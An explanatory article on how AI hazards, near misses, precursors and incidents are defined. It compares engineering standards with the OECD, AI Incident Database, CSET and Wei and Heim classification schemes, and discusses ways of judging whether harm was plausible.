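# AI hazards, near misses and precursor events: how to classify events in which harm was plausible but did not occur

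## What do hazard, risk, near miss and precursor mean?

An AI near miss is an event in which an AI system could have caused harm but did not, such as when a doctor spots a system's wrong answer before acting on it. Hazard and precursor are broader terms. A hazard is a potential source of harm, which may exist for years without anything happening, and a precursor is a step towards a particular accident. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power, rail and medicine have worked with these ideas for decades, largely because serious accidents are too rare to be their only source of lessons. People who track AI failures have begun to borrow the vocabulary, but applying it to AI is not straightforward, partly because the older fields never agreed on what the terms mean.

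An invented case illustrates most of the terms. A hospital buys an AI assistant that reads patients' charts and calculates drug doses. A unit conversion flaw makes the software treat a 1% solution as containing 1 milligram of drug per millilitre instead of 10. When a doctor prescribes 50 milligrams, the assistant orders 50 millilitres instead of 5, a tenfold overdose. The hospital starts using the assistant in one ward, and one afternoon it sends such an order. Either the pharmacist who checks orders notices and cancels it, or nobody notices and the patient is harmed.

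### From hazard to harm

The usual starting point is Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish for people who write safety standards. It defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm". By that definition, the conversion flaw is a hazard as soon as a programmer writes it, even if the software is never released. A hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard, and here it begins when the ward starts using the assistant. A hazardous event is an "event that can cause harm", which here is the order for 50 millilitres.

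Under the last definition, the order is a hazardous event whether or not anyone gets hurt. The 2014 edition of the guide replaced the term "harmful event", which earlier editions used. A hazardous event can also last over an extended period, according to the *hazardous event* entry (2013) in Electropedia, IEC's online vocabulary, so an assistant that slightly overdoses every patient for three months would also fit.

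Whether the flaw itself is a hazard is debatable. The Johner Institute's *hazard and hazardous situation*, an article from a medical-device consultancy, points out that the device standard ISO 14971 lists incorrect information among its examples of hazards, although wrong information cannot directly injure anyone and is only a link in a chain of causes. Many device companies therefore use "hazard" only for the end of that chain, which in the dosing case would be the toxicity of the drug. That definition suits an infusion pump but is awkward for AI, because much of what AI systems produce is information. Read strictly, it would mean that a dosing assistant with a broken conversion contains no hazard. The wider reading, which counts the flaw as a hazard, is more useful here.

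Guide 51 also defines harm narrowly, as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. *Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition* (Perset, Aranda and colleagues, 2023), a survey of terminology for the OECD, quotes EU data protection law, which defines damage more broadly to include discrimination, financial loss and loss of control over personal data. A hiring tool that unfairly rejects applicants causes harm only under a broader definition like this one, so whether its errors can be near misses depends on which definition is used.

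### Risk

Guide 51 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. The probability depends on exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm.

Some made-up numbers show how these fit together. Suppose the ward places 1,000 drug orders a month and 2 per cent of them involve the one per cent solution. The flaw then produces 20 tenfold orders. Suppose the pharmacist misses 5 per cent of those, and half the patients who receive the overdose suffer an injury. The expected number of injuries is

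1,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.5 per month,

or one every two months. The 1,000 orders are the exposure, meaning the number of opportunities for harm. The 5 per cent is a conditional probability: the chance that the check fails given that a wrong order has already arrived. Severity is still missing from the sum. An overdose that causes a day of nausea and one that stops the heart could have the same frequency and very different risk. Guide 51 speaks only of a "combination" of probability and severity, and does not require anyone to multiply them.

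Many people attribute the definition of risk as a combination of probability and consequence to ISO Guide 73, ISO's general vocabulary of risk management, but the guide's main definition is the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and that effect can be good or bad. In the text as Perset and colleagues reproduce it, probability and consequence appear only in a note on how people often express risk. ISO's newer vocabulary, *Risk management* (2022), keeps the broad approach because organisations also manage opportunities, but according to its introduction, a discipline may need to substitute its own terms. Safety is a good case for doing so, because someone classifying a tenfold overdose doesn't need a term that also covers good outcomes. The US standards agency NIST, in its framework for AI risk, also describes risk as a composite of an event's probability and the size of its consequences.

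### Near misses and safeguards

The IEC's Electropedia entry *incident* (2013) defines an incident as a "past hazardous event". The IEC adds in a note that an incident can be called an accident if harm resulted and a "near miss occurrence" if it did not. The pharmacist's catch and the patient's injury are therefore different outcomes of the same incident.

Under this test, it doesn't matter why the harm didn't happen. In the made-up ward, the pharmacist stops 19 of the 20 wrong orders each month. The other one reaches a patient, who by luck is unharmed half the time. In the broad sense, the 19 stopped orders are near misses, and so is an order that gives a patient ten times the intended dose but happens to cause no harm.

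The pharmacist's check is a safeguard: a measure that somebody has put in place to stop a path to harm. A visiting consultant who happens to glance at the screen and notice the figure prevents the same injury, but nobody had planned on the consultant. Guide 51 has a broader category, the "risk reduction measure", and ranks the options:

1. Inherently safe design, which would mean correcting the conversion or removing the need for one.
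2. Guards and protective devices, such as a pump that refuses to deliver more than a set volume.
3. Information for users, such as a warning to check the concentration by hand.

Built-in protection comes first because it tends to keep working, whereas even well-designed guards can fail or be defeated, and users may not follow instructions. Correcting the conversion removes the hazard, leaving nothing for a safeguard to catch. The pump limit and the pharmacist's check leave the hazard in place but interrupt its path to harm. The pharmacist's check fits the guide's examples of supervision and the organisation of work.

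AI developers rely heavily on measures to interrupt events that could lead to harm. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) lists input filtering, output monitoring, user identity checks, content moderation and incident response procedures among the processes that surround a frontier model. Permission checks and human reviewers serve the same purpose.

### Precursors

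People often use "precursor" and "near miss" as synonyms. In *A Note on Definitions* (2004), the National Academy of Engineering asked participants in a US workshop on accident precursors not to. The note defines a precursor as an event in the accident chain, and a near miss as an almost complete chain that would have ended in an accident if one more event had occurred. A near miss may consist of several precursors that happened and one that did not, which makes it a particularly severe precursor. The pharmacist's catch fits this definition of a near miss well because the flaw was live, the wrong order went out, and the only missing step was a failed check.

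The other difference is that a precursor must be defined relative to a specific outcome. In American nuclear safety, that outcome is damage to the reactor core. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* assesses two kinds of event. One is an initiating event, such as a loss of outside power, after which analysts calculate the conditional probability of core damage. The other is a degraded condition, in which equipment was broken or unavailable but no initiating event occurred. Either is a precursor if the probability passes a set threshold. Under the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2020), analysts assessing degraded equipment count the whole time it could not perform its safety function, including the time before anyone noticed.

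A precursor can exist without a near miss. Suppose the named accident is a patient's death from an overdose on the ward, and a software update disables the pumps' volume limit for three weeks. By chance, no wrong order arrives in that time, so nothing happens that could have hurt anyone, and there is no near miss to report. But one of the barriers between a wrong order and a patient's death is missing, which makes that death more likely. If the increase in probability is large enough to matter, the disabled limit is a precursor.

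An event can also be a near miss before anyone can call it a precursor. Suppose the assistant attaches one patient's allergy list to another patient's chart, and a nurse spots the error. This is already a near miss. To call it a precursor, someone must first say what accident it could lead to and how, which is easy for a reactor that engineers have modelled in detail but harder for newly released software.

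Even specialists don't agree on usage. The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding Accident Precursors*, which discusses the workshop's definition, widens "precursor" to any situation with some but not all of the ingredients of a worse one. It then adds that slightly different conditions would have led to the bad outcome, which brings the term close to "near miss" again. The choice of term is also political. In *Nuclear Near-Misses*, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, applies that label to every event for which the NRC sends out a special inspection team. The NRC and the industry object that the term is pejorative.

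### The same event under other rules

"Incident" is the most confusing term. ERA's *Incident*, from the EU's rail agency, reproduces the definition in the occupational safety standard ISO 45001, which covers any occurrence at work that "could or does" result in injury or ill health. That includes both near misses and accidents. Network Rail's *Incident*, from the company that runs Britain's rail infrastructure, defines the term as an unplanned event that could have resulted in an accident under different circumstances, which suggests that no accident followed. Many people writing about AI instead reserve "incident" for events that caused actual harm.

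In aviation, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010) defines an accident as an occurrence involving death, serious injury, major damage to the aircraft, or an aircraft that is missing or out of reach. An incident is an occurrence other than an accident that affects or could affect safety, and a "serious incident" is one whose circumstances indicate a high probability of an accident. The regulation lists examples such as an engine fire, even one that the crew put out, and a near collision that required an avoidance manoeuvre. Most people would call these near misses, but they can involve some harm, since a simple fracture of a passenger's nose does not legally count as a "serious injury". Hong Kong's air accident investigators, the AAIA, assess whether an accident was highly probable by looking at how few defences remained between the event and an accident.

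The European Union's 2017 medical device regulation uses "serious incident" both for events that caused serious harm and for events that might have. An incident is roughly any malfunction, deterioration, inadequate information or undesirable side-effect of a device on the market. It is serious if it led, "might have led or might lead" to death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious public health threat. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Questions and Answers on vigilance terms and concepts* (2023), guidance from representatives of the EU's member states, asks manufacturers to imagine less fortunate circumstances, for instance that no third party had intervened or that the patient had been more vulnerable. A manufacturer who cannot rule out a serious outcome must report the event, in most cases within 15 days. One of the group's examples of a malfunction is a software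 error that gives a patient the wrong dose.

If the dosing assistant counts as a medical device, the error the pharmacist caught and the patient's death are very probably both "serious incidents" under European law. An aviation regulator would put equivalent events in two different categories.

"Accident" also has conflicting definitions. Fraunhofer's *Accident*, a page from a German research organisation, includes one from an EU nuclear text that covers potential consequences and one from an EU rail directive that requires harmful ones. The meaning of "hazard" varies too. The OECD uses "AI hazard" for events and circumstances that could plausibly lead to an AI incident, whereas Guide 51 uses "hazard" only for the source of harm. Because usage varies so much, counts of "incidents" from two bodies cannot be compared until someone has checked both definitions. The least confusing course for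 AI is to keep "AI incident" for events in which a system led to actual harm, and "near miss" for those in which it could have but did not.

### System-theoretic hazard analysis

Some researchers now analyse frontier AI with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which defines "hazard" in yet another way. STPA treats safety as a control problem. Analysts first identify the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that could cause them. They then map who or what controls each process, look for control actions that could be unsafe, and trace the scenarios that could lead to those actions. Mylius applies STPA to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might leak the company's code.

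A loss in STPA is any harm, damage or cost that stakeholders find unacceptable, and Mylius's list includes lost productivity and reputation. A hazard is a "system state or set of conditions" that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are bad enough. Mylius's main example of a hazard is the agent transmitting sensitive data to outsiders, which looks more like a hazardous event in Guide 51's terms. In the dosing case, the STPA hazard would be the state in which an uncorrected tenfold order is active in the system. The conversion flaw would appear later in the analysis as one cause of that state.

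The method also covers actions that are not taken or are taken at the wrong time. The pharmacist might fail to cancel a bad order, cancel a good one, or cancel the bad one after the nurse has given the drug. The method can find hazards even when nothing is broken. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that a loss can occur even when every component operates properly. For example, an assistant without the flaw could correctly send the number 50, meaning milligrams, to a pump that correctly reads it as millilitres. Both would meet their own specifications, but the patient would get ten times the intended dose.

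A more recent analysis, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), includes the constraint that safeguards must match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities at all times. The corresponding hazard is a model whose capabilities exceed its safeguards. Like the disabled limit on the pumps, this is a lasting condition, so a record of near misses alone would not include it.

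| Term | Meaning | In the dosing example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | The unit-conversion flaw |
| Hazardous situation | A circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard | The ward is using the flawed assistant |
| Hazardous event | An event that can cause harm, whether or not it does | The assistant orders 50 ml instead of 5 ml |
| Risk | The combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be | One injury every two months on the made-up figures, together with how bad the injury is |
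| Safeguard | A measure that somebody has put in place to stop a path to harm | The pharmacist's check; the volume limit on the pump |
| Near miss | An event that could have caused harm and did not, whatever prevented it | The pharmacist cancels the order, or the patient receives the overdose and is unharmed |
| AI incident | An event in which an AI system led to actual harm | The overdose injures the patient |
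| Precursor | An event or condition that completes part of the path to a defined accident and so raises its probability | The pump limit is off for three weeks, with death from an overdose as the defined accident |

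## How do AI incident bodies classify events without harm?

Organisations that track AI failures largely agree that events in which an AI system hurt someone need their own category, but they disagree about where near misses belong. The OECD groups them with hazards, while the AI Incident Database, a prominent public collection of AI failures, groups them with incidents. Two pairs of researchers give near misses their own category, but one pair treats them as a kind of "issue" and the other as a kind of "incident".

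### How the OECD dropped its near-miss tier

In July and August 2022, the OECD held two informal workshops on how to define an AI incident. Participants included people from the European Commission, NIST and the AI Incident Database. They wanted to be able to record events in which an AI system "nearly caused" harm, and thought this would require several tiers. According to Perset and colleagues, the working definitions from this period had a tier for near misses, in which an AI system almost caused harm but circumstances, rather than safety measures, prevented it. Another tier, the "AI incident hazard", was for situations in which harm had not yet occurred but there was a relevant risk of it, or even a perceived one.

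Perset and colleagues illustrate the tiers with self-driving cars. Cars on sale with known defects are a hazard. If one fails to stop at a junction, the event is a near miss if it causes no identified harm and an AI incident if it does cause harm. This narrow wording would have excluded the pharmacist's catch in the dosing example, because the check is a safety measure.

The experts had ranked events by severity, from hazard through near miss and incident to severe incident. By October 2023 they had agreed to fold near misses into hazards, on the grounds that nobody could determine objectively when an event had come close to causing harm. For example, how close the car at the junction came to causing harm depends on where the nearest pedestrian was and how fast everyone was moving, and a news report may include neither. This mattered to the OECD because it was building a monitor that would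 take its events from the news.

The OECD published its definitions in May 2024. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event or circumstance, or a series of events, in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction causes at least one of these harms, whether directly or indirectly:

- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
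- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The OECD defines an AI hazard almost exactly as it defines an AI incident, except that the event or circumstance "could plausibly lead" to an AI incident. According to two notes to the definition, hazards include near misses, because they could have led to an AI incident, and "AI-related risks", to the extent that they could lead to one.

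Perset and Aranda also define a "serious AI hazard" as one that could plausibly lead to a death or similarly grave harm, up to a disaster that exceeds a community's capacity to cope. The plan in 2023 was to reserve the term for cases with a high probability of a serious incident. The 2024 definition has no such threshold and depends only on the severity of the harm, so it covers a remote but plausible chance of a death but not a near-certain minor injury. Several smaller hazards can also add up to a serious one, and each jurisdiction may decide for itself what counts as serious.

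### What the wide category gains and loses

The main advantage of these definitions is that nobody has to measure how close an event came to harm. Someone classifying a report needs to know only whether harm occurred and, if it did not, whether it plausibly could. A flaw that a researcher reports before anything has gone wrong can also be classified. The definitions are meant to be flexible, so a government can choose which part of the broad category to regulate.

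However, people can still disagree about whether harm was plausible, just as they can disagree about whether it was close, and plausibility is the easier standard to meet.

The larger problem is that one label now covers very different things. In the dosing example, the unit-conversion flaw is an OECD AI hazard from the day a programmer writes it, and so is the event in which the pharmacist cancels a tenfold overdose. A newspaper article warning that hospital software could miscalculate doses may describe a third hazard, since risks also count. But only the cancelled order shows that the flaw produces dangerous orders in practice and that a check caught one of them. The article may not concern any particular product. If the number of OECD AI hazards doubles in a year, there may have been more near misses, or people may just have written more about the dangers of AI.

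The wording also fits near misses badly. "Could plausibly lead" refers to the future, but a near miss is already over. Once the pharmacist has cancelled the order, that order cannot lead to harm. The event might still qualify because the same flaw could produce another order like it. But if the hospital corrects the software that evening, the main definition, read literally, no longer covers the event, which then counts only because of the note about near misses. The EU's medical device regulation avoids this problem by covering incidents that "might have led" to serious harm as well as those that might still do so.

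OECD papers also use "hazard" inconsistently. They define it as an event or circumstance, but sometimes use it in the engineers' sense of a source of harm. Perset and colleagues give poor training data and a system's ability to make inferences without human review as examples, and both are hazards in the engineers' sense. Perset and Aranda likewise include elements of a system's design, training and operating context. The same term can therefore refer to a bad dataset and to the near miss it causes a year later. If a hospital recorded one flaw and 11 near misses as 12 AI hazards, an engineer might look for 12 things to fix.

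### Incidents and issues in the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database opened to the public in November 2020 as a collection of harms and near harms, drawn mostly from press reports. Two years later it held more than 300 incidents, and its editors had a backlog of submissions that described a danger but no event. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed a second category, the "issue", for these submissions. It kept the definition of an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated" and defined an issue as an alleged harm "that has yet to occur or be detected".

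The distinction was modelled on computer security, where people record a known weakness in web server software separately from an event in which a server exposes private data. An exposure may prompt others to fix the weakness, but they should not have to wait for one. McGregor and colleagues thought the second tier would also be useful if countries start to penalise companies that fail to disclose incidents. A company could report a problem without conceding that it was an incident, and leave the classification for later.

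In a blog post of the same name, McGregor and colleagues gave three examples of news stories that are not incidents:

- A story about an AI "prosecutor" in China, said to press charges with 97% accuracy. They considered harm inevitable, but it had not happened yet.
- A warning that deepfakes create new risks for online relationships. It had no specific example.
- A report that slight changes to street signs can completely fool machine-learning algorithms. Nobody had yet exploited the weakness.

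In a harder case from the paper, the database had received at least nine reports about facial recognition that Israeli security forces used on Palestinians at checkpoints. The editors had not accepted these as incidents because they were waiting for a known case of misidentification. Arguably, they did not need to wait, because the system's existence alone affected Palestinians' rights to privacy and non-discrimination. McGregor and colleagues also give the counterargument that human operators might cause the same harms without the system, in which case the AI made no difference. Classifying the reports as an issue keeps them in the database without deciding which argument is right.

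Whether the checkpoint case involved harm depends on what counts as harm. The OECD's definition of an AI incident includes violations of human rights, so someone who accepts the argument about rights could call the checkpoint system an AI incident. Someone who looks only for a misidentified person would call it an AI hazard.

The database's current rules keep the two categories but define near harm more specifically. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires a chain of events that could readily have produced harm and an outside factor that prevented it. If a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, the event is a near harm and therefore an incident. If the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, the event usually does not qualify, because a built-in safeguard contained it.

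Many failures fall outside both categories. A chatbot outage is normally out of scope, however many users complain, unless it has serious consequences such as interrupting emergency care. An invented legal citation becomes an incident when a lawyer files it in court. If someone catches it in a private draft, it is normally an issue or just a product error.

Two careful editors could classify the dosing example differently under these rules. The wrong order had left the assistant and entered the ward's real workflow, which suggests near harm. But Atherton and McGregor allow an "AI system" to include human operators and organisational workflows. If the pharmacist's check is part of the system, catching the error looks more like the example of the robot that shuts itself down.

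### Two schemes with a separate near-miss category

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, developed its categories after its annotators worked through about 100 incidents from the AI Incident Database. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) distinguishes a "harm event", in which harm definitely occurred, from a "harm issue", in which harm did not occur but there was a reasonable probability that it could have. A near miss is a harm issue with an imminent potential for harm. In the version of the framework that CSET applies to the database, this potential is imminent if harm would have occurred if not for randomness, luck or an atypical intervention.

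An earlier CSET severity scale, reproduced by Perset and colleagues, did not separate actual from potential harm. Its "severe" category included both events that killed a small number of people and events that almost did. The newer framework puts these in different categories, so each can be counted separately.

However, CSET uses the near-miss category only for tangible harm, such as injury, financial loss or damage to property. For harmful content, discrimination and violations of rights, its version for the database does not separate events from issues. Hoffmann and Frase explain that the line is less clear for these harms and that the reports often lack the detail needed to draw it. The OECD's definitions may face the same problem, because they apply one division between actual and potential harm to all types of harm, from physical injury to breaches of copyright. For example, it is much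 less clear what it would mean for a hiring tool to nearly discriminate than for a car to nearly hit someone.

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, arrange four categories by how far a risk has developed. A hazard is a condition of the system, and it becomes a situation once the system meets an external environment. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, and a harm event is one that caused harm. Wei and Heim call hazards and situations "issues", and near misses and harm events "incidents".

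This scheme is the closest of the four to the engineering vocabulary, and the dosing example fits it easily, with the ward's use of the flawed assistant as the "situation". Separating issues from incidents also makes sense for collecting reports. In other industries, people often report near misses and harm events through the same system. But some AI hazards may be visible only to outside experts or to red-teamers, who probe a system for weaknesses, and these people may need a separate channel.

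Wei and Heim offer their definition of an incident as a working definition for a study of reporting systems in nine industries, and do not suggest that it could be used in practice as it stands. Their review of the AI governance literature found no consensus on what an AI incident is, and they wrote that this was still true in July 2025. Some definitions included near misses, others excluded them, and one included events in which AI had introduced a benefit.

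### One red light, four classifications

Hoffmann and Frase describe a self-driving car that fails to detect red lights when the sun is at a certain angle. It drives through one, and a pedestrian jumps out of the way at the last second. In a similar event in 2016, a self-driving Uber went through a red light and almost hit another car. The table classifies the pedestrian's escape and two variations under each scheme.

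| Scheme | The pedestrian jumps clear | The car hits the pedestrian | The junction is empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | AI hazard, and probably a serious one | AI incident | AI hazard |
| AI Incident Database | Incident, as near harm | Incident | Probably an incident |
| CSET | Near miss, a kind of harm issue | Harm event | Harm issue, but not a near miss |
| Wei and Heim | Near miss, a kind of incident | Harm event, a kind of incident | Near miss, on a broad reading |

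The clearest conflict is in the first column, where CSET classifies the pedestrian's escape as an issue and the AI Incident Database classifies it as an incident. They differ even though both use "issue" for potential harm and CSET built its scheme for that database.

The empty junction is harder to classify. Under Hoffmann and Frase's definitions, it is a harm issue, because the same failure could plausibly hurt someone later, but not a near miss, because nobody was in imminent danger. Under the OECD's 2022 working definitions, it would have been a near miss. Atherton and McGregor say that an unsafe manoeuvre is ordinarily an incident, but their test for near harm requires a credible chain of events that nearly produced harm, and with no one around there may not have been one. Wei and Heim ask only whether the event could have caused harm, and the answer depends on how much of the scene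 one may imagine being different.

Because of these differences, the same events can produce very different incident counts. Suppose that in one year there are 10 events with harm, 30 clear near misses, and 60 flaws and general warnings. Under the OECD's definitions, there are 10 incidents and 90 hazards. Under CSET's, there are 10 harm events and 90 harm issues, 30 of which are marked as near misses. Under Wei and Heim's, there are 40 incidents and 60 issues. The AI Incident Database could have up to 40 incidents, depending on how many of the near misses were stopped by a built-in safeguard. It also records harmed and nearly harmed parties in a single field, so its total does not show how many people were actually hurt.

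The choice matters more when a law requires companies to report incidents. Participants in the OECD's 2022 workshops thought mandatory reporting could discourage companies from coming forward, and so might capture near misses poorly. Wei and Heim found that mandates in other industries generally apply to severe harm, while near-miss reporting tends to be voluntary. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act defined a serious incident more broadly, as one that "leads, might have led or might lead" to outcomes such as a death. The text the European Parliament adopted in March 2024 covers only incidents that do lead to such harm. The pharmacist's catch could therefore be a serious incident under the EU's medical device rules but not under its AI Act.

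## When is it fair to say that harm was plausible?

The OECD's definition of a hazard depends on the word "plausibly", and the other schemes use phrases with much the same meaning, such as "could have". All of them require a judgement about what philosophers call a counterfactual, which is a claim about what would have happened if some fact had been different. People who say that a self-driving car "could have killed somebody" are imagining a version of the event in which somebody was in the way, but they rarely say how else that version differs from the real one.

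### What stays fixed and what may change

A reasonable judge of whether harm was plausible holds fixed the failure itself and the lasting features of the place, but lets chance details vary. Perset and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that fails to stop at a junction and harms nobody. If this happened on an empty road at three in the morning, the judge would hold fixed the failure to stop and the layout of the junction, but let the times at which other drivers arrived vary. If every fact stayed fixed, including the position of every other vehicle, a collision would have been impossible, and so would the harm in every other near miss. Letting any fact change would make every uneventful drive a near miss, because some version of it would always include a collision.

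That still leaves room for disagreement. Assume that a conflicting vehicle, meaning one that would reach the crossing point at the same moment, is present with probability 0.001 when the road is empty and 0.2 when it is busy. A judge who holds the hour fixed uses 0.001. Another judge might let the hour vary, because the defect could have shown itself at any time of day. If the road is busy for 8 hours out of 24, the average is

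(8 × 0.2 + 16 × 0.001) / 24 ≈ 0.067,

which is 67 times higher. Neither judge has made a mistake. The first figure describes this particular drive and the second describes the defect, but a record that says only "harm was plausible" doesn't reveal which one the judge had in mind.

Whoever judges plausibility also has to name the harm, because a minor harm may be plausible in a case where a death is not. A collision at walking pace would probably dent a car door, while one at 80 kilometres an hour would probably kill someone.

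"Plausible" falls somewhere between "possible" and "probable". A collision is possible if nothing rules it out, which is true of almost any moving car. It is probable if it is more likely than not, and with these figures it wasn't probable even on the busy road. In ordinary use, a harm is plausible if it could come about through a specific chain of events, each of a kind known to happen, without a string of coincidences. Without a number, this definition may be vague and subjective, but a numerical threshold could be arbitrary. Perset and colleagues point out the same dilemma for grades of severity.

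### Closeness

One way to test plausibility is to ask how little would have had to change for harm to occur. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard's modal account of risk builds on this idea. On this account, the risk of an event depends on how similar the actual world is to the nearest possible world in which the event happens.

*Varieties of Risk* (Ebert, Smith and Durbach, 2020) examines Pritchard's main example, which involves two bombs. The first explodes only if six particular numbers come up in the next lottery. The second explodes only if the weakest horse wins the Grand National by at least ten furlongs, the worst football team left in the FA Cup beats the best by ten goals, and the Queen spontaneously speaks a sentence of Polish in her next public speech. Pritchard stipulates that each bomb has a one in 14 million chance of exploding, but he considers the first riskier because only a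 few coloured balls would have to fall differently for it to explode, whereas the world would have to be very different for the second to explode.

When Ebert and colleagues put the two cases to 105 people, most judged the risks equal, although respondents tended to prefer the second bomb. The stipulated odds may also mislead people. A bookmaker quoted 5,000 to 1 for a result much like the football one, and if all three conditions had those odds and were independent, the second bomb would explode about once in 125 billion tries. Anyone who feels the second bomb is safer may be estimating its probability more realistically than the example's odds imply.

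Their main objection concerns a homeowner who is about to drill into a wall that may contain asbestos. No world is more similar to the actual world than the actual world itself, so if the wall contains asbestos, the modal risk is as high as it can be. The homeowner can't judge the risk to be low without first assuming that the wall has no asbestos. This is a serious problem for forecasts, but it matters less for near misses, because the judge usually already knows that the harm did not occur and is only asking how far away it was.

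Near misses pose a harder problem because there is no agreed measure of how similar the actual events were to ones in which harm occurs. If another car crossed the junction one second after the self-driving car, harm was clearly close. If the road was empty, the answer depends on how one describes the circumstances. Another driver might only have had to leave home ten minutes earlier, which is a small change. Or everyone nearby might have been asleep, in which case much more would have had to be different.

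The modal account also leaves out how many ways an event could have led to harm, because it counts only the closest path. If there were ten independent paths to harm, each with a probability of 1 per cent, the chance of harm by at least one was about 10 per cent. Hirvelä and Paterson's *A unified theory of risk* tries to fix this by making risk depend on both how close the harmful worlds are and what proportion of worlds they make up.

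Ebert and colleagues suggest another measure, normalcy, which depends on how much special explanation an outcome would need. No particular set of six lottery numbers needs explaining, because some set has to come up, but a ten-goal win by the worst team does. This is close to the everyday meaning of "plausible". A piano falling on a junction would need explaining, but a second car arriving there would not, whatever the hour, so normalcy can't distinguish the empty road from the busy one.

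### Probability

The second test is how likely harm was, given that the event occurred. For the car, this is the probability that a conflicting vehicle was present multiplied by the probability of an injury if one was. If half of such conflicts injure someone, the conditional probability of an injury is one in 2,000 on the empty road and one in 10 on the busy one.

These figures show that the failure on the busy road was 200 times as likely to cause harm, which a label could not convey. But calculating them requires information that may be missing. Nuclear regulators use detailed models of each plant, whereas someone classifying a news report about a car may not even know what time the incident happened. Someone also has to decide how high the probability must be for harm to count as plausible. Most people would accept one in 10 but might not accept one in 2,000.

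Low probabilities can also mislead when an event is likely to recur. If cars with the same defect run 10,000 empty junctions in a year, with a 1 in 2,000 chance of an injury each time, the expected number of injuries is five and the chance of at least one is over 99 per cent. Someone judging the defect can therefore call harm implausible on one drive but almost certain over a year. *Modeling Downward Counterfactual Events* (Lin and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar point about a tropical cyclone that came within 60 kilometres of Singapore in 2001. A storm so near the equator may occur only once in 100 to 400 years, but the chance of at least one during a typical 99-year property lease is between 22 and 63 per cent.

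### Measured margins

A third test, often used in aviation, is whether a measured quantity crossed a limit set in advance. In much of the airspace between airports, controllers must keep aircraft at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. If two aircraft have neither, the event counts as a loss of separation, even if neither crew noticed.

The International Civil Aviation Organization grades runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is wrongly on a surface meant for take-off and landing. Category A covers narrowly avoided collisions, and category B covers incursions with a significant potential for collision. Category C covers those with ample time or distance to avoid a collision, and category D covers those with no immediate safety consequences.

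A margin has a large advantage over the other tests because two people with the same radar data should agree on whether aircraft lost separation. The runway categories are less mechanical, since assessors must judge whether there was "significant potential" for a collision, and a margin is supposed to replace that kind of judgement. A margin also works only for dangers that somebody thought to measure. In July 2017 the pilots of an Air Canada jet landing at San Francisco mistook a taxiway for the runway beside it and descended to 18 metres above the ground before pulling up. Other airliners were waiting on the taxiway. A collision might have been the worst accident in the history of civil aviation, but the event strictly does not fit the runway-incursion categories, because a taxiway is not a surface meant for landing.

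Suppose the limit for the self-driving car is a gap of two seconds between it and any crossing vehicle. The table compares the tests, and the probability calculation lets the timing of traffic vary.

| Event | Closeness | Probability of injury, given the failure | Two-second margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road, nobody in sight | Disputed | 0.0005 | Not crossed |
| Busy road, nearest vehicle ten seconds away | Fairly close | 0.1 | Not crossed |
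| Busy road, a vehicle passes one second later | Very close | 0.1 | Crossed |

All three tests allow the narrow escape to rank above the empty road. They disagree about the middle event, in which the car met a chance gap in heavy traffic. The margin test groups it with the empty road, while the probability test groups it with the narrow escape. A different margin would change the result again. If the limit were the stop line, the car would have crossed it in all three events.

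Probability is the best basis for deciding whether harm was plausible, because it can account for luck in avoiding harm and for several paths to harm. Margins are better for routine recording, where speed and agreement matter more. Closeness is mainly useful for finding the path whose probability needs estimating.

### Imagining a worse outcome within limits

These tests are useful only once someone has thought of the harm. In *Downward Counterfactual Search for Extreme Events* (2019), the catastrophe risk analyst Gordon Woo proposes a systematic way to do this, which is to search for downward counterfactuals, or thoughts about the past in which things turned out worse than they did. People seldom have such thoughts unprompted. According to psychological research that Woo cites, nine out of ten counterfactual thoughts are about how things might have gone better.

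The search starts from a real event. An analyst looks for a change that would have made the loss somewhat greater, perhaps by 10 per cent, then for another that would have made it greater still, and stops when they can find no plausible way to increase it further. Woo recommends doing this in a group, with people taking turns to suggest the next change.

The earthquake that struck Nepal on 25 April 2015 killed about 9,000 people. It came shortly before noon on a Saturday, the one day of the week when all schools were closed, and it wrecked about 26,000 classrooms. Woo estimates that the death toll might well have exceeded 25,000 on a school day. This counterfactual is convincing because it changes only the time of the earthquake, and every time was about equally likely. The chance of the earthquake striking during lessons was therefore about 20 per cent.

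An analyst who searches without limits for ways an event could have been worse can turn any event into a catastrophe. Woo (2017), in *Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis*, asks what change would have pushed the system towards disaster and how likely that change was. The second question is the main protection against far-fetched scenarios. Lin and colleagues turn that question into rules that the analyst sets before starting. One rule defines which changes are acceptable. In the strictest version, no change may make the event less likely than it was before, and in a looser one, the probability may not fall below a chosen percentage of the original. Another rule determines when to stop, for example when a building standard fails or the death toll can rise no further.

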